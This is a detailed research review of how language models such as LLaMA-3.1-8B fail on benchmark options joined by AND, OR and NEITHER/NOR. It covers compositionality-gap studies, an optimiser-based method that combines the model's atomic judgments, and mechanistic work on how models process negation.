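Junias and Pacheco looked through LLaMA-3.1-8B's zero-shot errors and described four patterns, giving one example of each but no counts. Three of the four examples fit the rule.

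Their AND example asks what happens when heat is applied to combustible materials. The gold answer is "emits toxic fumes AND decomposes into gases", but the model chose "ignites rapidly AND melts into liquid". They call this single-statement dominance: the model settles on one highly plausible answer and fails to reject the other. This is the AND case in the table above. (It isn't a very good example of an error, though. They say that combustible materials don't melt, but candle wax does, and so do many plastics.)

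In the first NEITHER/NOR example, the question is where you buy a glass of wine. The model chose "NEITHER licensed restaurant NOR home kitchen", but the gold answer was "NEITHER public park NOR home kitchen". In the second, about where a child with no home might go, it chose "NEITHER youth shelter NOR foster care" instead of "NEITHER school event NOR family gathering". Junias and Pacheco list these as separate patterns, negation inversion and plausibility dominance. Under the highest-total rule, they are the same mistake, though the chosen pair has one plausible answer in the first example and two in the second.

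The OR example doesn't fit the rule. For the same question about heat, the gold answer is "ignites rapidly OR melts into liquid", but the model chose "melts into liquid OR burns without oxygen". Both options contain "melts into liquid", so the rule would pick the wrong one only if the model rated "burns without oxygen" above "ignites rapidly", which seems unlikely. Junias and Pacheco think the model treats OR as a sign that the two answers share a theme, and this example fits their explanation better.

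The rule accounts for the overall scores and most of the printed errors, but it remains a hypothesis. A simple test would be to show a model the same pairs joined by a comma, ask which pair fits the question best, and count how often it picks the pair it chose when the operators were present.

### Worked examples and written reasoning

Junias and Pacheco also put one, two or three solved examples in the prompt, all with the same operator as the item to be answered. On NEITHER/NOR, the macro-F1 of LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 13.1 with no examples to 5.3, 6.6 and 6.1 with one, two and three. Qwen2.5-7B also lost about half of its score. If the models had merely misunderstood the task, the examples should have helped. LLaMA-3.3-70B fell from 13.4 to 10.7 with three examples, while its AND score rose from 80.9 to 85.7 and its OR score from 70.9 to 77.5. This pattern would be expected if the examples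 made the model better at finding the most plausible pair but no better at reading the operator.

However, the examples were poor. The first NEITHER/NOR example is the question about Sammy, with its odd gold answer, "NEITHER sports arenas NOR train platforms". The second asks where a woman was heading if the only baggage she checked was a drawstring bag, and the gold answer is "NEITHER local gathering NOR short trip", although a short trip is the obvious guess. Only the third, about mouldy leftovers, is clear. From the first two, a model could learn that the right NEITHER/NOR option is one that names plausible answers. The drop with examples is therefore weak evidence that good examples wouldn't help.

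The 8B model's NEITHER/NOR scores also stayed low when it was prompted to reason carefully about each answer and the operator (chain-of-thought prompting). In the first paper, its score fell from 13.1 to 8.2 on the human-validated items and rose from 7.9 to 10.7 on the others. In the follow-up paper, it rose from 12.1 to 13.9 on the human-validated items. The first paper's limit of 200 to 300 tokens may have been tight for judging up to eight answers.

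LLaMA-3.3-70B gained more from writing out its reasoning. Its score in the follow-up paper rose from 17.1 to 23.2, which is still only about the level of guessing. The gain was larger on LOGICAL-SATA, from 18.9 to 28.9.

### Which conditions test the operator

A model can get full marks on AND and OR items by following the highest-total rule without using the operator, so these items mostly test whether it can identify plausible answers. On NEITHER/NOR items, a model that correctly judges which answers are plausible scores 100% if it uses the operator and 0% if it follows the rule.

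MIXED items separate them only some of the time. For a rule-follower with perfect yes-or-no knowledge, the outcome depends on the gold option:

| Gold option | What the highest-total rule does |
|---|---|
| AND, or OR with two plausible answers | right, unless a NEITHER/NOR option also has two plausible answers and ties |
| OR with one plausible answer | right if no wrong option contains a plausible answer, otherwise a tie or a loss |
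| NEITHER/NOR | wrong if any other option contains a plausible answer, otherwise a tie |

The most informative items include two options that join the same pair of answers with different operators. In the question about what Sarah thought the poison was, the AND and OR options that pair the herbal remedy with the sports drink both have a total of 1, although only the OR option is right. A third option, "child's flavored syrup AND sports hydration drink", also has a total of 1, so a model that followed the rule would have to choose among the three at random. Separate MIXED scores for such items would show much more about whether models use the operator than the overall score, and the data needed to calculate them are public.

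### Models that reason before answering

Nobody has published LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA scores for a model that reasons at length before it answers, as many of the strongest current models do. The "reasoning-specialized" model that Junias and Pacheco mention is Entailer-11B, a 2022 system that builds chains of supporting statements. It scored 3.2% on AND, far below chance, so it may have been unsuited to the format. The Gemini models can reason before answering, but Junias and Pacheco ran them with the same three-token limit as the other models, which leaves little room for reasoning.

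*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing reasoning models on compound options. It gave four open reasoning models and three ordinary ones 200 short inferences and asked whether each conclusion follows. Some inferences depend on "and" or "or". For example, "It is raining" doesn't imply that it is raining and cold. Formal logic and everyday judgment agree in cases like this, and the reasoning models were nearly perfect on them.

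The models did much worse where formal logic and everyday judgment disagree, because they tended to give the formally correct answer. If you are obliged to tell the truth, it follows formally that you are obliged to tell the truth or lie, but hardly anyone would accept this in conversation. On inferences of this type, every model tested gave the everyday answer less than half the time.

That habit would probably help with compound options. The benchmark counts "local events OR empty parks" as right because one good answer is enough. This is the formal reading of "or", though the phrase would be an odd way to say where Sammy might go. A model that applies the formal rules to the options might well do better on OR than the models tested so far, and perhaps on NEITHER/NOR too. But this is a guess, since none of Ozeki and colleagues' ten types of inference involves "neither … nor".

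However, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* that recent models often ignore a "not", for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" They negated questions that a model had answered correctly and asked them again. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 40% of the time. Among the six open models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%.

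LLaMA-3.1-8B does something similar when it keeps the licensed restaurant in a NEITHER/NOR option. The question about Spain is a different task, though. A person might well take it for a typing error and answer "Madrid" too, and the model has to come up with an alternative by itself, whereas a NEITHER/NOR item lists the right answer among four options.

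## Knowing the parts and failing to combine them

LLaMA-3.1-8B scored so far below chance on NEITHER/NOR items that it must be able to distinguish plausible answers from implausible ones to some extent. Researchers have to test the two steps separately to measure how well it judges each answer and how much accuracy it loses in combining two answers.

### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the set of cases where a model gets the parts of a problem right but their combination wrong. Press and colleagues described it in 2022 after asking GPT-3 family models two-step recall questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts.

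*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) repeats the test on newer models. In one task, the model is given a book's title and must give the author's birth year. It may correctly name John Boyne as the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* and 1971 as Boyne's birth year, but still give the wrong year when given only the title. If *f* maps a title to its author and *g* maps an author to their birth year, the gap is the share of titles *x* for which the model gets *g*(*f*(*x*)) wrong, among those for which it gets each step right on its own.

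On four such tasks, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest. Models that reason before answering did better. The gap was 18% for OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons this way, and 49% for GPT-4o, which does not.

The plain measure somewhat overstates the problem, because one correct answer may be luck. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as known only if a model gave it consistently when they reworded the question. This removed 15% to 44% of the cases the plain measure would have included. They then asked questions that combined facts, such as whether the telephone or flight came first. Three models knew the individual facts about equally well but failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of the remaining two-fact questions, though each figure comes from 25 questions or fewer. Across the whole test, which also had longer chains of facts,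 written reasoning cut failures by a factor of three to five.

*AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these tests to everyday reasoning. Each question needs one commonsense judgment and one arithmetic operation. For example, a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. All the electrical items have to go into a weatherproof cabinet, and the model must say how many there are.

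LLaMA-3.1-8B got both steps right on 68.3% of the questions when asked each step separately, but answered only 33.3% of the full questions correctly. For LLaMA-3.3-70B, the figures were 90.0% and 73.3%. The separate questions are simpler, since the arithmetic one names the items to count, but they were simpler for people too, and people showed no gap (78.9% on the separate steps and 82.8% on the full questions). Alazraki and colleagues found little or no gap on two older benchmarks where both steps were of the same kind, so a model's gap on one task doesn't reliably predict its gap on another.

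Compound options require a different kind of combination from the book question, where the second step needs the result of the first. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to fail at that second step. In a compound option, neither answer depends on the other, and the model only has to apply a short rule to two verdicts. But it needs more verdicts, because an item contains between five and six different atomic answers on average.

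A strict measure of this gap would be how often a model judges every atomic answer in an item correctly but still picks the wrong option. Junias and Pacheco don't report this, so the evidence comes from comparing average scores on different versions of the task.

### Testing each step by itself

In their first paper, Junias and Pacheco had LLaMA-3.1-8B judge the atomic answers one at a time. It judged 79.4% correctly on the human-validated half of the test set. Four of the seven answers to each question are implausible, so a model that rejected everything would score 57%. LLaMA clearly has a good deal of the relevant knowledge, but it still misjudges about one answer in five.

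They then removed the need for that knowledge. They told the model which atomic answers were plausible and asked whether the pair satisfied the operator. In two further tests, a program combined the model's own verdicts by the rules for AND, OR and NEITHER/NOR, first with only the right option to consider and then with the three distractors as well. These are the accuracies:

| Test | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | MIXED |
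|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers the full item | 72.0% | 62.2% | 13.9% | 42.7% |
| Model checks the operator, with the true labels supplied | 69.2% | 51.6% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Program combines the model's verdicts, right option only | 74.8% | 90.8% | 71.2% | 78.3% |
| Program combines the model's verdicts, all four options | 68.4% | 95.6% | 46.8% | 65.1% |

The scores for checking the operator are surprisingly low, since the task requires no knowledge of the world, only the rule that, say, one plausible answer is enough for OR. Junias and Pacheco don't state how often "yes" was correct, but if it was half the time, the model performed at close to chance on OR.

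This is evidence that the model has trouble with the rules themselves, but it doesn't explain the pattern in the full task. The model was worse at checking OR than NEITHER/NOR, but on full items it did far better on OR. Junias and Pacheco also don't print the prompt they used for this test, so confusing wording could account for some of the errors.

Adding the distractors lowered the program's score on NEITHER/NOR from 71.2% to 46.8%. A drop makes sense, because the model's verdicts can make a wrong option look right. But the score on OR rose from 90.8% to 95.6%, and it is hard to see how extra distractors could help. The likely cause is how the program chooses an answer when the verdicts accept several options or none, which Junias and Pacheco don't describe. The scores for single operators in this test therefore deserve little weight.

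The average across the four conditions is probably safer to rely on. It was 47.7% when the model answered by itself and 69.0% when the program combined the model's verdicts and chose among all four options. Junias and Pacheco conclude that the difficulty comes from an interaction between judging answers, applying operators and resisting distractors. They may be right, but their conclusion doesn't specify how much each contributes.

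### Leaving the logic to a program

In August 2026, Junias and Pacheco published a more careful version of the same idea. The language model is given only atomic answers to judge, and a program uses those judgments to evaluate the compound options.

The approach comes from structured prediction, in which a system makes several related decisions that have to fit together. In *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction*, Pauk and Pacheco (2025) had a model label the moral values in politicians' tweets and the roles of the people and things mentioned. When the model judged each label separately with true-or-false prompts, its answers broke two consistency rules nearly 1,300 times. A program that chose the best consistent set of labels removed every violation and made the labels slightly more accurate. Pauk and Pacheco argue that prompting alone can't guarantee consistency because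 nothing in how a model generates text enforces it.

#### Scoring the answers

The method first splits each option into its two atomic answers and its operator. An answer that appears in several options gets a single score.

For each atomic answer, the prompt gives the question, a restatement of what the question requires, and two choices. Choice A is that the answer meets the requirement, and choice B is that it does not. If the model assigns a probability of *p* to A and *q* to B, the answer's score is *s* = *p* / (*p* + *q*). For example, probabilities of 0.60 and 0.20 give a score of 0.75.

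Calibration then adjusts the scores so that they better estimate how likely each answer is to be plausible. The best-performing version, relative calibration, uses four measurements for each score: its size, its distance from the item's average, its rank within the item, and how far it falls below the item's highest score. A logistic regression (a standard formula for turning several measurements into a probability) learns how much weight to give each measurement, using the true labels of 2,400 training items.

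#### Choosing the option

The last step is an integer linear program, an optimiser that here sets a group of yes-or-no variables to get the highest possible total without breaking any of its constraints. Each atomic answer *a* has a variable *y*ₐ, which is 1 if the program treats the answer as plausible and 0 if not. Each option *i* has a variable *x*ᵢ, which is 1 if the option is right. For an option whose answers have the variables *y*₁ and *y*₂, the constraints are:

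- AND: *x* ≤ *y*₁, *x* ≤ *y*₂ and *x* ≥ *y*₁ + *y*₂ − 1
- OR: *x* ≥ *y*₁, *x* ≥ *y*₂ and *x* ≤ *y*₁ + *y*₂
- NEITHER/NOR: *x* ≤ 1 − *y*₁, *x* ≤ 1 − *y*₂ and *x* ≥ 1 − *y*₁ − *y*₂

These inequalities reproduce the truth table. With NEITHER/NOR, for instance, *x* must be 0 if either answer is plausible and 1 if both are implausible. One more constraint, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄ = 1, requires exactly one option to be correct.

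Among all the settings that satisfy the constraints, the program picks the one with the highest value of

Σₐ [*s*ₐ*y*ₐ + (1 − *s*ₐ)(1 − *y*ₐ)].

An answer adds *s* to the total if the program accepts it and 1 − *s* if the program rejects it. Going against the model's verdict therefore lowers the total only slightly when *s* is near 0.5, but by much more when it is near 0 or 1.

The OR version of the question about where Sammy might go to find people shows how this works. The scores below are invented.

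| Atomic answer | Score | Model's verdict | Program's final setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| local events | 0.95 | plausible | plausible |
| sports arenas | 0.60 | plausible | implausible |
| train platforms | 0.40 | implausible | implausible |
| quiet retreats | 0.10 | implausible | implausible |
| empty parks | 0.10 | implausible | implausible |

Each of the first four answers is paired with "empty parks" in a different option. The model's verdicts make two options right, the one with local events and the one with sports arenas, but the constraints allow only one. Rejecting sports arenas carries a penalty of only 0.20 (0.60 − 0.40), while rejecting local events carries a penalty of 0.90 (0.95 − 0.05). The program therefore rejects sports arenas and chooses "local events OR empty parks", the gold answer. The correction comes from the limit of one right option, not from any information about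 sports arenas.

### How much the program recovers

These are LLaMA-3.1-8B's macro-F1 scores on the human-validated items:

| Method | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | MIXED | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, zero-shot | 68.6 | 54.4 | 12.1 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| Model alone, chain-of-thought | 70.1 | 62.3 | 13.9 | 46.1 | 48.3 |
| Scores multiplied, no optimiser | 72.7 | 74.2 | 74.5 | 67.4 | 72.2 |
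| Optimiser, uncalibrated scores | 72.4 | 85.2 | 75.1 | 70.3 | 75.8 |
| Optimiser, relative calibration | 71.8 | 84.0 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 77.0 |

The overall score rises from 48.3, the model's best score alone, to 77.0, and the NEITHER/NOR score rises from 13.9 to 76.8. The same model made all the plausibility judgments, so lack of knowledge can't be the main reason it does so badly on NEITHER/NOR items by itself.

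Most of the improvement comes from judging the two answers separately and applying the right rule to each operator, and the optimiser adds only a small part. A much simpler method that scores each option from its two answers' scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, and picks the highest reaches 72.2. It uses *s*₁*s*₂ for AND, 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) for OR, and (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) for NEITHER/NOR.

The optimiser does help on OR, because the simple formula can score a pair of mediocre answers above a pair with one good answer. For example, a right pair with scores of 0.70 and 0.05 gets 0.715, while a wrong pair with 0.50 and 0.45 gets 0.725. If the item contained only those two options, the optimiser would choose the right pair, because accepting the answer at 0.70 and rejecting the other three gives a smaller penalty.

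Calibration helps most on MIXED items. If a model accepts answers too readily, the bias largely cancels out when all four options share an operator, because it affects them in much the same way. In a MIXED item, the same bias favours AND and OR options over NEITHER/NOR ones. Only MIXED items can therefore depend on where the cut-off lies, which is again the difference between ranking and verdicts.

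The model's verdicts are weaker than a score of 75.8 suggests. When Junias and Pacheco turned the scores into yes-or-no verdicts, with a cut-off of 0.5, and applied the truth table, 57.6% of the items ended up with no right option or more than one. On those items, the answer had to come from comparing scores, which is closer to ranking. This supports premise 4, that models which rank answers well often fail at verdicts, although LLaMA-3.1-8B ranks only moderately well.

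#### Larger models

The optimiser raised the overall score of every model tested, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, by at least 17.8 points over the best result from prompting alone. LLaMA-3.3-70B's score rose from 59.5 to 77.8 without calibration, and from 23.2 to 74.9 on NEITHER/NOR.

On AND items, however, the 70B model did better without the optimiser. It scored 81.6 zero-shot and 84.3 with chain-of-thought, compared with 78.3 when the optimiser combined its scores. Picking the most plausible pair is enough to solve most AND items, and a model given all the options can compare the answers directly, which it can't do when it judges them one at a time.

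The 70B model is much better than the 8B model at answering full items by itself, but its lead shrinks to two points (77.8 against 75.8) when a program combines each model's judgments of the atomic answers. Either the two models judge atomic answers about equally well, or the benchmark's labels include enough debatable cases to limit both scores.

### The same test without common sense

Debatable labels are less of a worry in LOGICAL-SATA, which Junias and Pacheco built from SATA-Bench, a collection of select-all-that-apply questions in which people had already marked each answer as correct or incorrect for a given passage. Junias and Pacheco kept questions with at least two correct and three incorrect answers, and paired the answers by the same rules as before. This produced 5,400 items from 1,350 questions, again split equally among AND, OR, NEITHER/NOR and MIXED.

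One MIXED item is about a decision by the Council of the European Union to appoint members of a committee on social security. The model must say which concepts the document includes:

- A: NEITHER advisory committee (EU) NOR Maghreb
- B: advisory committee (EU) OR social security
- C: NEITHER advisory committee (EU) NOR social security
- D: special polymer OR uncultivated land

Option B is correct. Option C combines the same two answers with a different operator, so a model that ignores operators can't distinguish B from C.

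The results closely match those on LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA. On its own, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored at best 47.6 overall, and with the full method it scored 75.6. On NEITHER/NOR, the score rose from 15.2 to 73.4. Multiplying the scores without the optimiser gave 69.7 overall. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, scored 87.5% and 80.0% on a sample of 40 items.

This makes it unlikely that the low NEITHER/NOR scores come mainly from the labels that GPT-4o-mini wrote for the commonsense items. Here the labels came from people, the passage contains the evidence, and many wrong answers are as easy to dismiss as "special polymer", yet the model still scored well below chance. Model size also made a clearer difference on this benchmark. With the optimiser and no calibration, the 70B model reached 81.4, or 84.0 with a different way of scoring the answers, compared with 72.2 for the 8B model.

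### Dividing up the shortfall

The follow-up results allow a rough estimate of how much the 8B model loses at each stage on LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA. With uncalibrated scores, the optimiser reaches 75.8, so about 24 points are still missing when a program does the logic. The model alone, zero-shot, reaches 45.7, which is another 30 points lower. By operator, the points lost are:

| | AND | OR | NEITHER/NOR | MIXED | Overall |
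|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still missing when the program does the logic | 27.6 | 14.8 | 24.9 | 29.7 | 24.2 |
| Lost in addition when the model answers alone | 3.8 | 30.8 | 63.0 | 24.0 | 30.1 |

When the program combines the atomic answers, nearly all of the shortfall on AND remains, so the errors there come mainly from the atomic answers themselves. Most of the shortfall on NEITHER/NOR disappears, and that condition accounts for about half of all the points the model loses by answering without the program.

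The 24 points aren't all errors of common sense. Some are plain mistakes. When asked for an uncommon side effect of drinking alcohol, the model accepted "frequent restroom visits", apparently because it failed to account for the word "uncommon". Others are debatable. When asked where you see tiny shampoo bottles away from home, it accepted hotels, vacation rentals, cruise shops and gym showers, and a person might well do the same.

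The effect of a scoring error depends on the operator. Asked what could have a hot handle, the model gave "plastic container" a score of 0.917 and "glass jar" 0.877. The method still chose the right OR option, which contained "metal saucepan" at 0.981. In the AND version it wrongly chose "metal saucepan AND plastic container", and in the MIXED version it rejected the correct "NEITHER glass jar NOR plastic container".

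### What the program knows and the model doesn't

The program has several kinds of help that the model does not get when it answers alone, so the 30-point difference may not be due only to a failure to combine answers.

The most important difference is that the constraints state exactly when each kind of option is right, while the direct prompt only says to select the correct option. It doesn't explain that "NEITHER local events NOR train platforms" counts as correct if both are bad answers to the question. A model has to infer this, even though the option would be a very odd reply to "Where might he go?" Some of the 63 points lost on NEITHER/NOR may therefore come from misunderstanding the task rather than from an inability to apply the rule.

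The program also uses the exactly-one rule to revise verdicts, as it did with sports arenas. A model answering alone has to pick one option, but nobody tells it to use that fact to revise its verdicts. This advantage seems modest, since the optimiser beats simple multiplication by only 3.6 points. It also depends on the multiple-choice format, because outside such a test there is no guarantee that exactly one of four combinations is sensible.

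Other differences are smaller or harder to measure:

- Each atomic prompt restates what the question requires. For a question about where you can see a mountain in your own home, the restatement is that someone can see a mountain from inside their home.
- The atomic prompts contain solved examples, and the zero-shot prompt does not. Giving the direct prompt three examples raises its overall score only from 45.7 to 47.3, though its NEITHER/NOR examples may have been misleading.
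- The method queries the model about 5.6 times per question, compared with once for the direct prompt.
- Calibration uses the benchmark's own labels. It adds 1.2 points to the overall score, and the estimate of 30 points leaves it out.

So the model loses 30 points by answering alone under this particular prompt. Some of that loss may come from real difficulty with combining verdicts, and some may come from the prompt not explaining the rules. The test with the true labels supplied suggests that some of the difficulty is real, at least for the 8B model, but that test also has problems.

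A fairer comparison would give the model the same information the program has. The direct prompt would define the three operators, state that exactly one option is right, and restate what the question requires. The model would then write a verdict on each atomic answer before choosing. If it did badly on NEITHER/NOR even when its own verdicts implied the right option, that would be strong evidence that it can't combine what it knows. The chain-of-thought prompts come closest to this, but they don't define the operators either.

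## Why negated options are the hardest

To judge a NEITHER/NOR option, a model has to combine its verdicts on two answers and also negate them, since the option is right only when both answers are bad. Either step could cause the collapse in scores. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score rose from 13.9 to 76.8 when a program did both steps using the model's verdicts, so the result doesn't show which step is responsible.

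Testing models on sentences with a single "not" can help separate the difficulty of negation from the difficulty of combining answers. These sentences contain nothing to combine, so if models fail on them too, negation alone is enough to cause errors.

### One "not" is enough

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models of about 7 billion parameters on 648 pairs of unfinished sentences. One pair was "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The team compared each model's raw scores for two possible next words, here "frog" and "dog", and counted the model as right if the correct word scored higher. Random guessing would score 50%.

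| Model | Plain sentences | Negated sentences | Preference shifted the right way | Negated, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

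The "preference shifted" column shows that the models do react to "not". In at least 95% of pairs, "not" moved the preference in the right direction, but often not far enough to change which word the model preferred, and the models got only about half of the negated sentences right. For example, a model might rate "frog" 400 times as likely as "dog" in the plain sentence and only three times as likely in the negated one. That is a large shift, but the model still wrongly prefers "frog".

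This is a weak test, because a shift of any size counts. But the shift does rule out the simplest explanation, that the models are unaffected by the negating word.

### The shortcut account

A language model processes a prompt through a stack of layers, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them. Each layer contains attention modules, which copy information from earlier words to the current position. The layers' contributions add up to the scores for the next word.

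Zhou and colleagues argue that two of these contributions compete. Early layers attach "not" to the word it negates, and middle layers then favour words that fit "not an amphibian". Slightly later, other attention modules favour words that usually go with "amphibian", such as "frog", with or without a preceding "not". If this shortcut, as Zhou and colleagues call it, is strong enough, the model gives the wrong answer even though an earlier layer had produced something close to the right one.

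To test this, they switched off the attention modules from a chosen layer upwards by restricting them to the current word and the start of the prompt. Doing this from layer 17 up raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated sentences from 50.5% to 67.8%. All six models improved, and their accuracy on plain sentences stayed close to normal. Switching off attention in a few layers around layer 14 instead made Llama-3.1 much worse at negated sentences, so the helpful and harmful steps seem to happen in nearby layers.

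This is good evidence that the shortcut exists, but the shortcut accounts for only part of the failure. The improvement closes less than 40% of Llama-3.1's gap between plain and negated sentences. It is also slightly overstated, because the team tried every starting layer and reported the best one.

Scores near 50% on negated sentences do not appear to come from guessing. Across saved copies of OLMo-2 from different stages of training, accuracy on these sentences fell sharply early on and then recovered, whereas guessing would have kept it near 50%. The tendency to favour associated words apparently forms early, and later training only partly corrects it.

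### Repeating a known answer

Yoon and colleagues, whose question "What is not the capital of Spain?" came up earlier, studied the same problem on a larger scale. They built 105,048 pairs of questions, each with an original and a negated version, from six existing benchmarks covering general facts, short fictional documents and images. The negated versions used "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They counted a model's reply to the negated version only if the model had answered the original correctly, so lack of knowledge can't explain the errors.

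LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model behind most of the results on compound options, did worst, changing its answer in only 28.9% of cases, compared with 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. Larger models did better in Google's Gemma 3, the only family tested at several sizes. The version with 4 billion parameters changed its answer 39.1% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the 12-billion version and 62.6% for the 27-billion version.

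Yoon and colleagues don't say whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 were allowed to reason before answering. That matters because a model that first wrote "the capital is Madrid, so I need another city" would probably get the question right. Until someone runs the test with reasoning on and off, these figures are poor evidence of what the two models can do at their best.

There is no human score for comparison either. Three of the researchers checked samples of the questions and grading, but nobody took the test. The filtering instructions also allowed questions that would be unusual in conversation, so the set contains many that nobody would normally ask.

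When models did change their answer, they nearly always gave the right kind of thing, such as another city. They also favoured certain answers. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer only 34.2% of the time when the answer it had to avoid was also its most common answer to negated questions of that type, compared with 53.2% when it was not. Some of this difference probably comes from the measure itself, because each time the model repeats an answer it should avoid, that answer becomes more likely to count as its most common.

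Models also repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it, though this pattern was stronger in some models than in others. This may seem surprising, since knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.

### Two accounts of what happens inside

The two teams agree that models have some mechanism for processing negation and that other processes often override it, but they disagree about how the mechanism works and why this happens.

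According to Zhou and colleagues, models mainly build a representation of "not Y". They looked at which words the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B favoured. For "not a gas", the words included "solid", and for "not in Asia" they included "America". They used another language model to check the examples, and it identified at least one such word in more than 80% of them and signs that the layers were suppressing words related to Y in more than 30%. The 80% figure is generous because the second model saw the top ten words from each of nine layers, and one match among those 90 words was enough.

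According to Yoon and colleagues, a "not" weakens the model's recall of the original answer, keeps the type of answer in play and makes the model favour a particular answer of that type. For "What is not the capital of Spain?", the model recalls "Madrid" less strongly, still looks for a city, and leans towards "Paris". The favoured answer depends little on which answer the question excludes, so this mechanism can lead a model to favour Madrid even when Madrid is excluded. That would never happen if the model represented "any city except Madrid".

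Both descriptions could be right, because the teams used different kinds of question. "Not a gas" has natural opposites, so a model can learn to link it with "solid". "Not the capital of Spain" has no natural opposite and fits thousands of cities, so a model may fall back on a stock answer. The teams also used different kinds of model. Zhou and colleagues used base models, which have only learned to continue text, while Yoon and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions and did most of their analysis of model internals on Gemma 3 12B.

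Their explanations of the failures are closer than they look. As a simplification, let *m* be the support for "Madrid" before the negation takes effect, *c* the amount by which the negation reduces it, and *p* the support for "Paris". The model repeats "Madrid" whenever

*m* − *c* > *p*.

Zhou and colleagues blame a separate mechanism that makes *m* too large, while Yoon and colleagues blame a correction that makes *c* too small. Either would make the left side too large, so we can't tell from a wrong answer alone which one is responsible.

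Experiments on the models provide evidence for both. Switching off late attention reduces the unwanted support and raises accuracy. Yoon and colleagues instead strengthened the correction. In 606 cases where Gemma 3 12B had repeated its answer, they doubled the effect of the "not" on 256 selected neurons, which are small units inside the model. The model then repeated its answer in only 58.6% of those cases. Strengthening similar numbers of randomly chosen parts had almost no effect.

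The link with confidence remains unexplained. A confident model might recall "Madrid" too strongly for the usual correction to overcome, but Yoon and colleagues didn't find stronger recall in the failures of any of the four models they examined. They measured recall through the parts of the model they had identified, and in the smallest model it was weaker when the model failed.

Training can reduce the problem. Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to make a bigger correction when it was more confident, using questions from only one benchmark. On the other five benchmarks, the share of changed answers rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, with little loss of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers did about as well by that measure, but largely because the model kept repeating the same few answers. High scores after fine-tuning, including the 85% to 90% that fine-tuned models reach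 on NEITHER/NOR, are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what a negation means.

### The same negation in different words

If models struggled with the logic of negation, it shouldn't matter much how a question expresses it. In fact it matters enormously.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably", "might" and "must". In a typical question, the model is told that Savir must be at the party and asked whether it is true that he will probably be there. The models had to answer immediately, with reasoning switched off or set to its lowest level where possible.

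The team wrote some negated questions in two ways, with "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it not correct that". Taken literally, the two mean the same. Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix ("incorrect" or "invalid") and 33.6% with the separate "not". Some of the stronger models had the largest gaps:

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% |
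| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 51.0% | 35.6% |

Gemma 4 12B scored 13.7% on yes-or-no questions, far below the roughly 50% that confusion would produce. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that he'll be there?" is ambiguous in English. People often use it to mean "He'll be there, won't he?", and the natural reply is then "yes" if he will. The answer key requires "no". If the model read every question in the conversational way, scoring its answers by that reading would raise its result to 86.3%. Much of the apparent failure may therefore come from a sensible reading of oddly worded questions.

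That can't be the full explanation, though. "Is it not probable that" also invites agreement, but average accuracy on it was 56.5%, in line with most of the other negated forms, compared with only 29.2% on "Does it not follow that".

Many of the models also leaned towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. To detect this, Hasan and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was "yes" and those whose correct answer was "no", then took the lower figure. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%. When the team used only questions without negation, ten did, so negation isn't the main cause of this weakness. The bias is a reason to be careful with any test of negation that uses yes-or-no answers.

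NEITHER/NOR items avoid that problem because the model chooses among four letters. But LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA expresses this operator in only one way, so its scores don't show whether models have trouble with negation or with the phrase "NEITHER … NOR". Rewriting the options as "local events and train platforms are both bad answers" would help separate the two.

### From a single "not" to NEITHER/NOR

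Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Yoon and colleagues used compound options, so any explanation of the NEITHER/NOR collapse that draws on their work is an inference.

In all three cases, models choose something that fits the topic and would be right without the negation. The highest-total rule, in which a model picks the most plausible pair and ignores the operator, resembles the shortcut that favours "frog" after "not an amphibian". When Junias and Pacheco supplied the true labels, LLaMA-3.1-8B did slightly better on NEITHER/NOR than on OR. This also fits the pattern and suggests that "neither" is most harmful when another answer is attractive, though that test had problems of its own.

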